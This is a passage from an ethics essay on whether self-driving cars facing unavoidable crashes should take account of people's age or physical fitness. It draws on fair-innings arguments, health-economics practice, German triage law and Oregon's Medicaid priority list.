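Sex and wealth also predict how long someone will live. Women outlive men in almost every country. Raj Chetty and colleagues found in 2016 that 40-year-old American men in the richest 1% could expect to live about 15 years longer than those in the poorest 1%. A rule that maximised years of life would therefore favour sparing the executive over a poorer person, other things being equal. Anyone who wants to count differences in life expectancy due to age but not those due to wealth needs a further principle to justify treating them differently.

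### A fair innings

Harris first argues against using age at all. Everyone who wants to go on living values the same thing, the rest of their life, and hardly anyone knows how long that will be. Someone with six months left may treasure them as much as a teenager treasures 60 years. If rescuers pass over a cancer patient because she has only six months left, she suffers twice, first from the disease and then from the rescuers' decision. And if a fire trapped a class of students in their twenties, it would seem wrong to rescue the youngest first.

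Harris concedes that most people feel differently about a two-day-old baby and a 90-year-old. The fair innings argument is an attempt to explain why. It is based on a reasonable span of life, such as 70 years. Under this argument, people who die before 70 miss out on years they could fairly expect, while people who live past 70 have had their share and can regard any further years as a bonus. Everyone under 70 has an equal claim to reach that age.

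The threshold is hard to maintain. A 30-year-old competing with a 40-year-old for treatment can argue that 40 years already looks like a fairer innings than 30. If that argument holds, it applies at every age, and the rule becomes "always save the younger person".

Harris considers a reply based on running. If most people need seven minutes to run a mile, someone who gets four minutes has not had a fairer chance than someone who gets three, because neither can finish. Similarly, if a full life takes 70 years, someone who gets 40 years may not have had a fairer chance than someone who gets 30. But Harris thinks this is only partly right, since people value the distance they have covered as well as reaching the end. He would leave the categories vague and prefer the younger person only when no reasonable person would doubt that the older one is nearing old age and the younger one is not. Otherwise,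 he would choose at random.

A programmer must define the age categories precisely. With a threshold of 70, a car would kill a 71-year-old to spare a 69-year-old, which is hard to defend as fair. The programmer could instead leave a wide gap between the categories, for example by applying the rule only when one person is under 40 and the other is over 75.

In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) treats a fair innings as measurable and adjusts it for quality of life, so someone who has spent decades in pain has had less of one than their age suggests. He concludes that fairness between generations requires more discrimination against the elderly than efficiency alone would. An efficient health service already prefers a patient who would gain 20 years to one who would gain five. Williams's approach would also give it some reason to prefer the younger of two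 patients who would each gain five years.

What counts as a normal lifespan also changes. Hazra revisits Williams's argument in a world with 125 million people aged 80 or over, and questions whether longer lives place an unfair burden on the young. The United Nations expects the number of people in this age group to triple by 2050.

### Equality over complete lives

In *Justice between Age Groups*, the philosopher Norman Daniels explains why rationing by age differs from rationing by race or sex. A hospital that favours white patients takes from some people to give to others, whereas one that always favours the young gives each person more at one stage of life and less at another. Daniels compares this with saving, where someone who spends less at 30 to have more at 70 may be making a mistake but is not treating anyone unjustly. For Daniels, the fair policy is therefore the one a prudent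 person would choose for their own whole life.

Daniels is writing about institutions such as pensions and health insurance, but some goods do not average out over a lifetime in the same way. In *Moral Equality and Age Discrimination*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2023) discusses Juliana Bidadanure's example of Unequal City, where young people live in beautiful homes and old people in miserable, overcrowded ones. Everyone gets the same over a complete life, since the old once lived in the beautiful homes too, but many people still find the city objectionable.

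Bidadanure (2023), in *Justice Across Ages*, explains this by arguing that benefits should be fair over complete lives, but that people should also be able to relate to one another as equals at every moment. Two flatmates can fairly take turns doing the chores but not dominating each other, even if each gets exactly one year in charge. Bidadanure treats basic liberties the same way, so it would be wrong to give everyone free speech only until the age of 60, even though everyone would have it for the same number of years.

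Whether age can justify a rule for cars depends largely on whether a higher risk in old age is just a burden that everyone takes on in turn, like the chores, or marks old people as those who must give way when lives are at stake, which is closer to domination. The second reading seems more plausible for a general rule that the older person always dies, even when the choice is between a 50-year-old and a 40-year-old. It is less convincing for a rule that only favoured children over people in their eighties, many of whom would support it.

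Equality over complete lives can also favour an older person. In *A Fair Innings or a Complete Life*, Wagland imagines a young man who has used 350 units of society's resources and a woman twice his age who has used 200. Under the fair innings argument, he should get the next treatment because he has lived less time, but she should get it if the aim is to equalise resources over complete lives.

### Special duties to children

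Adults have duties to children that they do not have to one another. Children depend on others for protection, have little say in where they go, and are bad at judging traffic. Almost every country has ratified the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which makes the child's best interests a primary consideration in decisions that concern children.

These duties apply only to children, so they give no reason to prefer a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old. They also do not depend on how long a child will live, so a child with a fatal illness has the same claim to protection as a healthy one.

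A duty to protect children does not obviously include a duty to kill someone else in their place. Parents must feed their children, but may not take another person's only food to do it. If the duty exists because children are dependent and judge traffic poorly, it should also cover an 85-year-old with dementia. Someone who favours sparing children could reply that a society has a special responsibility for people it is bringing up. That may be right, but it supports slowing down near playgrounds much more clearly than steering into an elderly person to spare a child.

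### A baby or a 20-year-old

The table shows who should be spared on each ground if a car must hit one of two people. It measures equality over complete lives by years lived, so the person who has lived fewer years has the stronger claim.

| The car must hit one of | Years ahead | Fair innings | Equality over complete lives | Duties to children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An 8-year-old and an 80-year-old | Spare the child | Spare the child | Spare the child | Spare the child |
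| A baby and a 20-year-old | Spare the baby | Equal chance | Spare the baby | Spare the baby |
| A 30-year-old and a 40-year-old | Spare the 30-year-old | Equal chance | Spare the 30-year-old | No preference |
| A 30-year-old with a year to live and a healthy 75-year-old | Spare the 75-year-old | Spare the 30-year-old | Spare the 30-year-old | No preference |

Persad and colleagues disagree with most of the second row. They think the death of a 20-year-old woman is intuitively worse than that of a two-month-old girl, even though the baby has lived less. The woman has a much more developed personality and has used what others invested in her to begin projects she has not finished. Their proposal for allocating scarce medical treatment, the complete lives system, therefore gives priority to people between roughly 15 and 40. It also considers other factors, such as the number of lives saved.

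Geoffrey Goodwin and Justin Landy found a similar pattern in *Valuing Different Human Lives* (2014). Their respondents put children before adults, but often put older children before younger ones, mainly because older children have more meaningful relationships. The Moral Machine's respondents, by contrast, spared the baby more often than almost any other character. A manufacturer that wanted to "protect the young" would have to choose between these views. Under the complete lives system, its car could kill a baby to save a student, which few governments would want to defend in public.

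### Thirteen minutes of life

The idea that everyone takes a turn at being young leads to an argument for sparing the young that resembles the Ethics Commission's argument for reducing casualties. Suppose that everyone has a one-in-a-million chance of being in a dilemma with an older person while young, and the same chance of being in one with a younger person while old. One of the two people always dies, and the younger would lose 60 years of life while the older would lose 10.

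| Rule | Risk of death while young | Risk of death while old | Lifetime risk | Expected loss of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at random | 0.5 in a million | 0.5 in a million | 1 in a million | 18.4 minutes |
| Spare the young | 0 | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 5.3 minutes |
| Spare the old | 1 in a million | 0 | 1 in a million | 31.6 minutes |

If the car chooses at random, each person's expected loss is half a millionth of 60 years plus half a millionth of 10 years, or 35 millionths of a year. If it spares the young, the loss is one millionth of 10 years. The difference is 25 millionths of a year:

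0.000025 × 525,960 minutes ≈ 13 minutes

Sparing the young therefore adds about 13 minutes to everyone's life expectancy. It moves each person's risk of being killed to later in life, when they have fewer years left, without reducing their lifetime risk.

The lifetime argument avoids Harris's point that a pensioner may value the rest of her life as much as a teenager does, because it concerns when one person would rather face the danger, not a comparison between two people who both want to live. Nearly everyone would rather face it at 70 than at 20.

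The benefit is only thirteen minutes because dilemmas are rare in the example. Its figures work out to about one a year in a country of Germany's size. Choosing at random would already spare the younger person half the time, so the rule would save about 25 years of life annually across the country.

### The Commission's test

The Ethics Commission accepted programs that lower every road user's risk equally, because they are in everyone's interest beforehand.

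A rule that spared the young would satisfy this reason for people who lived under it from birth. They would all have grounds to accept it at the start of their lives, because each would gain the same 13 minutes and none would know whether they would be among the few who died because of it in old age.

But the rule would fail the test as the Commission worded it, because it lowers nobody's total risk of death. It would also double the risk to older road users compared with choosing at random, and they would know which group they were in. A rule about age passes only if the test is changed to count years of life instead of deaths, and to judge each person's position over a whole lifetime instead of on the day the car is driving. Both changes are reasonable, but they aren't neutral, because counting years allowed one 10-year-old to outweigh six pensioners and judging whole lifetimes made Unequal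 City look fair.

The argument still weakens one defence of the ban on using age. A rule favouring the young, unlike one favouring executives, is in the interest of every newborn who will live under it. Supporters of the ban need another reason, such as Bidadanure's requirement that people stand as equals at every age.

### People who are already old

A person who is 70 when the rule takes effect did not benefit from it when she was young, because human drivers made no systematic effort to hit someone older instead. Her risk now rises by half a millionth, and with 10 years of life remaining, she loses about 2.6 minutes of expected life. Someone who moves to Germany at 65 from a country without the rule also takes on the added risk without having benefited earlier.

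Daniels treats fairness between people born at different times as a separate problem from fairness between age groups. *Age rationing and prudential lifespan account in Norman Daniels' Just health* (2009) explains that treating life stages unequally can be fair, but people born at different times should get roughly the same ratio of benefits to contributions. The first generation of pensioners under a new state pension usually gains because it receives payments after contributing little. Under a rule that spared the young, the first generation of old people would be disadvantaged without having benefited from the rule when they were young.

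A government could not solve this by phasing the rule in. Each time the car spares a young person, an older person dies, and for decades all the older people would be ones who had missed out on the rule's protection when they were young. The government could compensate them in other ways, such as longer green phases at pedestrian crossings, which could easily make up 2.6 minutes of expected life. That would be enough if one sees the problem as a loss of expected time, but not if one sees it as a loss of equal standing.

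### Equal worth

Opponents of any age rule often say that having fewer years left does not reduce a person's worth. The German Constitutional Court took this view of passengers on a hijacked plane, who might have only minutes to live.

This is a strong objection to a car that adds up years of life, because the car gives people less weight as they age. It is weaker against the fair innings argument. Harris holds that everyone's wish to stay alive deserves the same respect, however long they have left. Both the child and the pensioner suffer an injustice if they die early, but the child suffers the further injustice of missing a normal life. Someone who gives the last place in a lifeboat to a child for this reason does not have to believe that the adult's life is worth less.

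Wagland describes a different objection by the philosopher Geoffrey Cupit. On Cupit's view, people have the same moral status throughout their lives, and age discrimination is wrong because it treats someone as having less status than they had when younger. Such discrimination would then be wrong even if everyone experienced it in turn. But the objection holds only if being second in line for rescue lowers a person's status, which someone who accepts the fair innings argument would deny.

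### Guessing ages

In tests published by the US standards institute NIST in 2024, the best software estimated age from a photograph with an average error of about three years. The photographs were mostly clear pictures of faces, whereas a car may have to estimate the age of someone at night, from behind, or wearing a hood.

Mistakes about who is younger reduce the benefit of an age rule. If the car correctly identified the younger person 80% of the time, the gain in the lifetime example would fall from 13 minutes to about 8. The car would make few mistakes when comparing a small child with a man using a walking frame, but many when comparing a 45-year-old with a 55-year-old. This is another reason to limit any rule to large differences in age.

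The errors would affect some people more than others. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that the claim that everyone ages is true only of age in years. By other measures, people age at very different rates, and some never grow old. Someone who has slept on the streets for years may look 70 at 50. A car that judged age by appearance would put that person in the group it hits two decades early, so a rule about age could bring back some of the discrimination by status that hardly anyone wants.

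### Seven 60-year-olds for one 20-year-old

Health economists have asked the public about age for decades, usually in questions about treatments or safety programmes rather than accidents. They often measure the strength of a preference by making one option gradually less attractive. *How economics could extend the scope of ethical discourse* (Williams, 2001) describes two equally large groups with life expectancies of 78 and 73. Respondents can give everyone two extra years or give only the worse-off group four. Researchers then reduce the four years to three and later to two. Anyone who still chooses to help only the worse-off group at two years would deny the other group two years just to narrow the gap, even though this saves nothing.

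*Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney, drew on surveys of about 3,000 US households. The median respondent valued saving one 20-year-old as much as saving seven 60-year-olds. If people live to 80, a 20-year-old has three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, so the median respondent's preference for the young was more than twice as strong as remaining years alone would imply.

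It would be a mistake to program a car with this ratio, because the car would then kill six 60-year-olds to spare one student. The answers are over 30 years old and concern public programmes that would save people nobody could identify. In Goodwin and Landy's study, respondents saw people of different ages as more equal in their right not to be killed than in their claim to be saved. Evidence from medicine therefore probably overstates how much the public would want age to count when a car steers at someone.

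More recent studies also find support for favouring the young. In a survey during the Covid pandemic, 68% of the US directors of children's heart-lung machine programmes who responded wanted young patients to have priority, while 32% disagreed.

Karen Huang and colleagues tested something close to the lifetime argument in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias in Resource Allocation During the COVID-19 Crisis* (2021). In two studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, they asked some people which policy they would want for the last ventilator if they did not know whether they were the younger or the older patient. This increased support for saving the younger patient and reversed older participants' initial opposition, so young people's self-interest does not fully explain the preference. But the question gave participants an equal chance of being either patient and left out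 Bidadanure's concerns, such as what it is like to be old in a society with that policy.

### Why the Global Burden of Disease study dropped age weights

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much healthy life people lose to each disease and injury. From the 1990s, it counted some years as more valuable than others. The weight for a year lived at age x was:

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

A year at age 25 counted as about 1.5 years, and a year at age 5 or 70 as about 0.7. Christopher Murray, who led the study, defended this on the grounds that young adults and the middle-aged support children and the elderly, so other people also suffer when they fall ill. The study also discounted future years by 3% a year. For someone who would otherwise live to 80, the two adjustments had the following effect:

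| Age at death | Years lost | Years lost after both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 33 |
| 20 | 60 | 35 |
| 70 | 10 | 5.4 |

The death of a 20-year-old therefore counted slightly more than that of a newborn, as Persad and colleagues think it should.

The researchers dropped both adjustments from the edition they published in 2012, after consulting philosophers and economists. They had decided that the study should measure lost health itself, not how much society values it. A year of health therefore counts the same at any age, and anyone who wants to give some years priority can do so openly in a later step.

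With age weights removed, a newborn's death counts eight times as much as a 70-year-old's in the study, up from about six times. Removing the weights treats each year of life equally, which can conflict with Rule 9's equal treatment of each person.

### What health bodies do now

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Under its current methods, which date from 2022, NICE also normally gives a QALY the same value whoever receives it. In earlier guidance on social value judgements, NICE said that patients should not lose access to treatment simply because of their age, but it allowed age to matter where it was a good indicator of how patients would respond.

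NICE does give extra weight to treatments for severe illness, and it measures severity in two ways. Absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs that patients lose compared with healthy people of the same age, which tends to favour the young. Proportional shortfall is the share of their remaining QALYs that they lose, which treats an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old facing death much the same. NICE uses whichever measure gives the higher weight, up to 1.7. Both patients would get the maximum weight, but saving the 20-year-old would still produce many more QALYs.

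Other public bodies use age mainly to predict risk. Britain offered Covid vaccines to the oldest people first because they were most likely to die. Officials who openly value old people less have met resistance. In 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency published an alternative analysis of air pollution rules that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults. Critics called this a "senior death discount", and the agency abandoned it the following year. Awad and colleagues predict a backlash if cars give children no priority, but the agency's experience suggests that a government could also face one for valuing the elderly less.

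These policies show that a government can count years of life when it plans services and still refuse to let officials choose individuals by age. None of them is a precedent for a car that chooses between two people, because NICE compares treatments for large groups of patients, and an 80-year-old who is denied one drug can still get other care.

### The narrowest exception

An exception to Rule 9 would avoid most of the objections if it applied only when a car with failed brakes must hit either a child or someone clearly old, with equal numbers on each side and no real doubt about which is which. The four grounds support the same choice in that case, and no one would have to choose between a baby and a 20-year-old or sacrifice several pensioners for one child.

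The ban on using age is easier to question than the ban on using status, because adopting this exception would not show contempt for old people the way favouring executives would show contempt for the poor. But the exception would require every driverless car to classify the people around it by age to change the outcome of a handful of accidents. Courts and manufacturers would soon face arguments about 17-year-olds and fit 74-year-olds. Everyone over a certain age would also know that a machine would hit them first.

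Lower speeds near schools and playgrounds protect children without these drawbacks. Based on the figures in the lifetime example, sparing the young in every dilemma would save about 25 years of life annually in a country the size of Germany. Preventing the death of one 10-year-old by driving more slowly would save about 70 years, without an older person dying instead.

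## Fitness: bodily condition and the chance of survival

People who want a car to spare an athlete instead of an overweight person may think that the athlete's life is worth more, or that the overweight person is to blame for their weight. Engineers could also use bodily condition to predict who would survive the impact. A car that relied on this prediction would usually spare the less fit person, because a robust body withstands a collision better than a frail one.

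The Moral Machine's respondents had a modest preference for sparing the fit. The site showed them who would die in each outcome, and an athlete's strength did not change this, so they can hardly have been thinking about who would survive the impact. Some may have assumed that the athlete would live longer afterwards, which is the same argument about remaining years of life that is made for sparing the young.

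### Two pedestrians

Suppose a car with failed brakes must hit either a fit pedestrian or a frail one. The impact would kill the fit pedestrian with probability 0.2 and the frail one with probability 0.5. These figures are invented, but the difference between them matters more than their exact values.

| Rule | Fit person's risk of death | Frail person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
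| Spare the fit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimise deaths | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Choose by chance | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The last figure is the average of the other two:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

The crowd preference and harm reduction therefore point in opposite directions. Following the crowd would be worse even than ignoring bodily condition.

Obesity is not the same as frailty, but some evidence also links it to a lower chance of surviving a crash. Thomas Rice and Motao Zhu compared drivers who had been in the same fatal collisions in the US and reported in 2013 that severely obese drivers were about 80% more likely to die than drivers of normal weight. This may not hold for pedestrians, since some of the added risk to drivers could come from seat belts that fit larger bodies badly.

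The example also shows that equal treatment can mean an equal chance of being hit or an equal risk of death. If the car chooses at random, both people are equally likely to be hit, but the frail person is two and a half times as likely to die. To give them the same risk of death, the car would have to hit the fit person five times out of seven. Each would then have a risk of about 0.14, and the expected number of deaths would be about 0.29.

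Scanlon's test requires comparing the two people's objections one at a time, and this comparison favours the frail person. If the car minimises deaths instead of choosing by chance, the fit person's risk rises by 0.1, while the frail person's falls by 0.25. The same kind of comparison supported ignoring social status, but here it supports using fitness.

### Whether predicting survival is a banned distinction

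A car that minimised deaths in this way would almost certainly violate Rule 9, which bans distinctions based on "physical or mental constitution".

Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act leaves slightly more room for argument because it prohibits *weighting* people by personal characteristics. A manufacturer could say that its car gives both lives the same weight and only estimates how likely each person is to die. Frailty would then be an input to the forecast, like speed. An opponent could reply that the car hits the fit person every time because of their body, whatever the manufacturer calls the calculation. The German government's memorandum supports this reply, since it repeats the Commission's examples of personal features. A manufacturer would therefore take a considerable legal risk by relying on the distinction between weighting and estimating.

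It is less clear whether the ban *should* go this far. Dworkin's objection to external preferences does not apply to a rule that saves lives, so the practical objections are stronger than his. The car would have to assess the body of everyone it might hit. It can detect a walking frame but not a weak heart, and the person with the frame may be a healthy 30-year-old with a broken ankle. Mistakes about fitness would cancel much of the rule's benefit.

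### How planning software estimates injury

Software can take injuries into account without assessing anyone's body. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a program that repeatedly generates many possible paths for the car and estimates the risk each one poses to every road user nearby. It rejects paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk if a better one is available, then chooses the path that scores best overall.

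Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. To estimate the harm to road user A in a collision with B, the program first calculates how abruptly A's speed would change:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle of the collision. A second formula converts the result into a harm score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

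The score represents the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients c₀, c₁ and c_area from US crash reports, with separate models for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. c_area depends on where the impact hits the road user. The researchers deliberately left out age, gender and other personal characteristics, and they did not rank death against a lifelong injury.

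The program then compares paths by weighing the aims of keeping the average risk low, spreading risk evenly and limiting the worst harm that anyone could suffer. It also gives somewhat less weight to the risk to people who are responsible for the danger.

In the example with two pedestrians, the program would give both the same harm score if the collisions were otherwise alike, so it would not favour either. If an engineer changed the scores to 0.2 for the fit pedestrian and 0.5 for the other, the path towards the fit person would have the lower average risk (0.1 instead of 0.25), the smaller difference in risk (0.2 instead of 0.5) and the smaller worst harm (0.2 instead of 0.5). All three principles would then send the car towards the fit person. The decision to leave personal features out of the harm score prevents this, not the program's fairness principles.

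Using mass to predict harm could reintroduce bodily condition as a factor. If a 1,500 kg car hit a stationary pedestrian at 50 km/h, the first formula would give a change in speed of 48.1 km/h for a 60 kg person and 46.3 km/h for a 120 kg person. A program that estimated each pedestrian's weight would therefore predict slightly less harm to the heavier person and, other things being equal, steer towards them. Using one standard mass for all pedestrians would avoid this.

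Leaving out personal features also has a drawback, because a score based on averages understates the danger to frail people. This affects ordinary driving as well as dilemmas, since the car may leave a frail cyclist a gap that is safe only for a robust one. Leaving larger gaps for all cyclists would reduce the problem without classifying anyone.

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the program in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. They left out the responsibility principle and weighted the others equally. Compared with a program that considered only the risk to its own car, it considerably reduced the highest risks to pedestrians and cyclists, while the highest risks to the car stayed similar. The program can therefore protect vulnerable groups of road users without distinguishing between the people in them.

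### Survival chances in German hospitals

German law on intensive care has had to distinguish predicting survival from judging the value of a life. During the Covid pandemic, a group of people with disabilities and chronic conditions feared that doctors would pass them over if hospitals ran out of intensive care beds. Medical associations had recommended giving priority to patients with better prospects, and listed frailty and serious additional illnesses as signs of poor prospects.

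In *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), the order that decided their complaint, the Federal Constitutional Court held that parliament had violated the constitution by doing nothing to protect disabled people in such a shortage. The court still allowed doctors to consider how likely a patient is to survive the acute illness, because this does not involve judging the worth of a life.

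The court treated long-term survival differently. If doctors chose the patient likely to live longest, they would regularly pass over people whose disabilities shortened their lives, and stereotypes could lead them to underestimate how long those people would live. The court also saw a danger in frailty scales, because someone who needs help with washing and dressing may get a high score even if this need has little to do with their chance of surviving an infection.

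This reasoning counts against one possible defence of sparing the athlete, that a fit person has more years ahead. It gives some support to a car that minimises deaths, because the chance of surviving an impact resembles the chance of surviving an acute illness. But in hospital, minimising deaths favours the fit patient. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator for two patients who would both die without it. With it, a fit patient has an 80% chance of survival and a frail one 50%. Giving it to the fit patient leads to 1.2 expected deaths, and giving it to the frail patient leads to 1.5. On the road, the same aim favours the frail pedestrian, because a fit one is more likely to survive the impact.

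A car that steered towards the fit person would therefore not usually cause the disadvantage to disabled people that concerned the court. Rule 9 also protects the fit person.

Parliament responded to the order in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), the section applied only when an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage. Doctors could base the decision only on a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not on disability, age or frailty. Two doctors with at least two years' experience in intensive care normally had to examine the patients independently and agree, a procedure no car could match in the moment before a crash.

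The statute also prohibited doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another with better prospects. A similar limit would make sense for cars. Even if survival chances could decide between two people already in danger, they would not justify swerving into a fit person on the pavement because that person is more likely to survive.

In an order published on 4 November 2025, the Constitutional Court declared section 5c void. Doctors had complained that it interfered with their freedom to practise their profession. The court agreed, because the constitution leaves such rules to the federal states and parliament had no power to make them. Two of the eight judges dissented. The court did not decide whether the content of the rules, including the use of short-term survival chances, was acceptable.

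The 2021 duty to protect disabled people also remains. According to the Library of Congress, the court said that the states could pass similar rules or that parliament could regulate contracts between doctors and patients.

In *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), the regional medical association Ärztekammer Bremen welcomed the decision. The complainants included two emergency and intensive care doctors from Bremerhaven. But Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, called the ruling a fatal signal in *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts zu Triage-Regelungen ist ein fatales Signal* (2025), partly because protection might now depend on where a patient lived. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules.

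### Oregon's priority list

In 1992 the US government refused to approve a health plan that relied partly on a public survey about living with illness and disability. The case shows how people's low opinion of a bodily condition can enter a calculation that looks neutral.

Roggin (1994), in *The "Oregon Plan" and the ADA*, traces the Oregon plan to 1987. Oregon had stopped paying for certain transplants for about 11 people a year and put the money into care for more than 1,500 pregnant women. That December the state refused to fund a bone marrow transplant for Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia. He died after raising $80,000 of the $100,000 he needed.

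The publicity led the legislature to reconsider the whole system. It decided to extend Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, to almost everyone below the poverty line. To pay for this, the programme would cover only treatments that ranked high enough on a list.

An 11-member commission compiled the list of 709 pairs, each consisting of a condition and its treatment. It collected the public's views in two ways:

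- **A telephone survey:** 1,000 residents rated life with various conditions from 0 (death) to 100 (good health). The lowest ratings went to being confined to a bed or a wheelchair that someone else controlled, to alcohol or drug addiction, and to using a wheelchair or walker independently.
- **Community meetings:** More than 1,000 people attended 47 meetings about what mattered in health care. Of these participants, 93% were white and 70% had been to college.

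The commission grouped the treatments into 17 categories, such as those that prevent death and lead to full recovery. Within each category, it ranked them by net benefit, the expected result with treatment minus the expected result without it. The survey ratings helped determine how good each result was. The commissioners then moved items that seemed out of place. In 1991 the legislature agreed to fund the first 587 items on the list.

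The ratings could disadvantage disabled people. Suppose the public rates life in a wheelchair at 50 out of 100, while wheelchair users rate it at 80. Saving the life of someone who will then need a wheelchair is worth 50 points by the public's ratings and 80 by the users'. A low rating can also help people at risk of disability, because preventing the need for a wheelchair is worth 50 points by the public's ratings and only 20 by the users'. The ratings are most troubling when they make saving a disabled person's life seem less worthwhile.

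Oregon needed federal permission to change its Medicaid programme. On 3 August 1992 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bans discrimination against disabled people in public services. HHS (1992) argued that the survey "quantifies stereotypic assumptions about persons with disabilities". Research had found that people without a disability systematically underrate life with one. Oregon's own commission had noticed that respondents who had experienced a condition considered it less severe than other respondents did.

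HHS also criticised the commissioners' adjustments, which gave weight to "quality of life" and "ability to function". It objected to particular rankings too, including one that excluded life support for extremely small babies born before 23 weeks, although the plan covered treatment for larger babies.

### The criticism and the revision

The state and the federal government disagreed about how much the survey had mattered. HHS cited an Oregon analysis that gave every condition the same value instead of using the survey's ratings. This change moved more than 120 treatments at least 30 places, and one moved 161. But Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the ratings had relatively little effect on the final list. It found that the commissioners' own judgements had overshadowed the original calculation. The commissioners had moved 40% of the items at least 50 places.

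Both claims can be true. If about 120 of 709 treatments moved 30 places or more, the other five-sixths moved less. But a treatment near the cut-off could still lose its funding after a small move.

As Roggin recounts, the legal scholar Alexander Capron made the more basic criticism that giving every condition the same value falsely suggests people would find all outcomes equally good. The test therefore shows that the ratings affected the list, not that prejudice did. Capron accepted that the ADA might prohibit denying care to a group because of disability, but thought it absurd to read the law as preventing a state from spending limited money on other conditions first.

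Capron is right that any sensible ranking must compare outcomes. A state cannot count relief from constant pain as a benefit without judging that life with the pain is worse. But this does not justify using ratings by people who have never had the condition, or using ratings to decide whose life to save. In *Oregon's Denial* (1992), the philosopher Paul Menzel also thought that the charge of bias could not be dismissed out of hand.

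Oregon's governor, Barbara Roberts, maintained that the original method was legal and that disability groups had helped with it. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, replied in a letter to the *New York Times* that many such groups had written to object, and that opponents would have sued if the government had approved the plan. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the letter.

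The commission submitted a revised list in November 1992. It had discarded the survey and removed "quality of life" and "ability to function" from its adjustments. It ranked treatments first by how well they prevented death, then by how well they returned patients to being symptom-free, and finally by cost. The legislature funded 568 of the new list's 688 items.

The outgoing Bush administration made no decision, and the Clinton administration approved the plan on 19 March 1993, subject to 29 conditions. One condition was that Oregon stop ranking treatments by whether they removed all symptoms, since some disabled people can never be free of symptoms. This followed a Justice Department opinion. According to *Breakthrough or Barrier?* (1993), from NASHP, a policy organisation for state health officials, the opinion allowed Oregon to consider medical effectiveness, but not whether a treatment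 enabled someone to perform certain functions. It also barred Oregon from refusing to cover infertility treatment just because Oregonians did not value it highly. The commission then ranked treatments by their ability to prevent death and used cost to break ties, though it still adjusted the results by hand.

The American and German authorities reached similar conclusions in different ways. Both allowed officials or doctors to consider whether treatment would save a life, and both objected to criteria that made a disabled person's life count for less. A car programmed to follow the fitness preferences of the Moral Machine's respondents would be closer to Oregon's first list than to its final one, because it would use the public's view of certain bodies as a reason to let people with those bodies die.

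Objections to measuring quality of life continued in Oregon. In a presentation, the State of Oregon (2024) noted that quality-adjusted life years, if used carelessly, give lower scores to anyone who will not return to perfect health. Also in 2024, the Oregon Legislature's *Enrolled Senate Bill 1508* generally barred the state's health commission from relying on such measures.

According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026), the state funded 470 of the list's 641 lines in 2026. The federal government has given Oregon until 1 January 2027 to stop using the funding line to decide what Medicaid covers. The list will then lose its original role and serve as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary.

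### Responsibility for one's weight

Some people may want a car to spare the fit because they blame overweight people for their condition. They might argue that people should bear the consequences of their own choices, that overweight people chose to eat too much and exercise too little, and that the car should therefore hit them if it has to hit somebody.

The claim about choice is at best partly true. In 1990 Albert Stunkard and colleagues reported that the body mass indexes of identical twins raised apart correlated at about 0.7, nearly as high as for those raised together. Genes evidently explain much of why some people in a society are heavier than others.

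They do not explain why obesity has become much more common within a few generations, which points to changes in food and daily life. In an experiment that Kevin Hall and colleagues published in 2019, 20 adults spent two weeks on each of two diets, eating as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet, although both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fibre.

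Drugs that reduce appetite provide further evidence that body weight depends on more than character. In a large trial published in 2021, people who took semaglutide lost about 15% of their body weight in 68 weeks, compared with about 2% for those on a placebo. Both groups received advice on diet and exercise, so the difference was presumably due to the drug.

Some people do lose weight by changing their habits. But a car cannot distinguish someone who never tried from someone who has dieted for 20 years, or from someone who gained weight because of a medicine.

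Prejudice is another reason to distrust the argument. Christian Crandall found in 1994 that people who thought weight was a matter of willpower tended to dislike fat people more. Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji later analysed 4.4 million online tests of attitudes towards social groups and found that, by 2016, automatic bias had weakened for race and sexual orientation but strengthened for body weight. People may therefore blame fat people partly to justify a dislike they already have.

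Even if someone were fully responsible for their weight, it would not follow that a car should hit them. They may have accepted a higher risk of diabetes, but their weight did not cause the brake failure. A pedestrian who runs into the road against a red light, by contrast, has helped to create the danger. The responsibility principle in Geisslinger and colleagues' program concerns conduct of this kind, along with the greater danger that heavy vehicles pose to others. It never discounts a responsible person's risk to zero.

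Oregon's plan raised the same issue. The commission included "personal responsibility" among the values it took from its public consultations. Its first list put liver transplants for people with alcoholic cirrhosis on line 690, too low for funding, and those for other kinds of cirrhosis on line 366. HHS saw no medical basis for the difference and regarded it as discrimination against people with alcoholism. It suggested that Oregon could instead require evidence that patients had enough support to stay sober.

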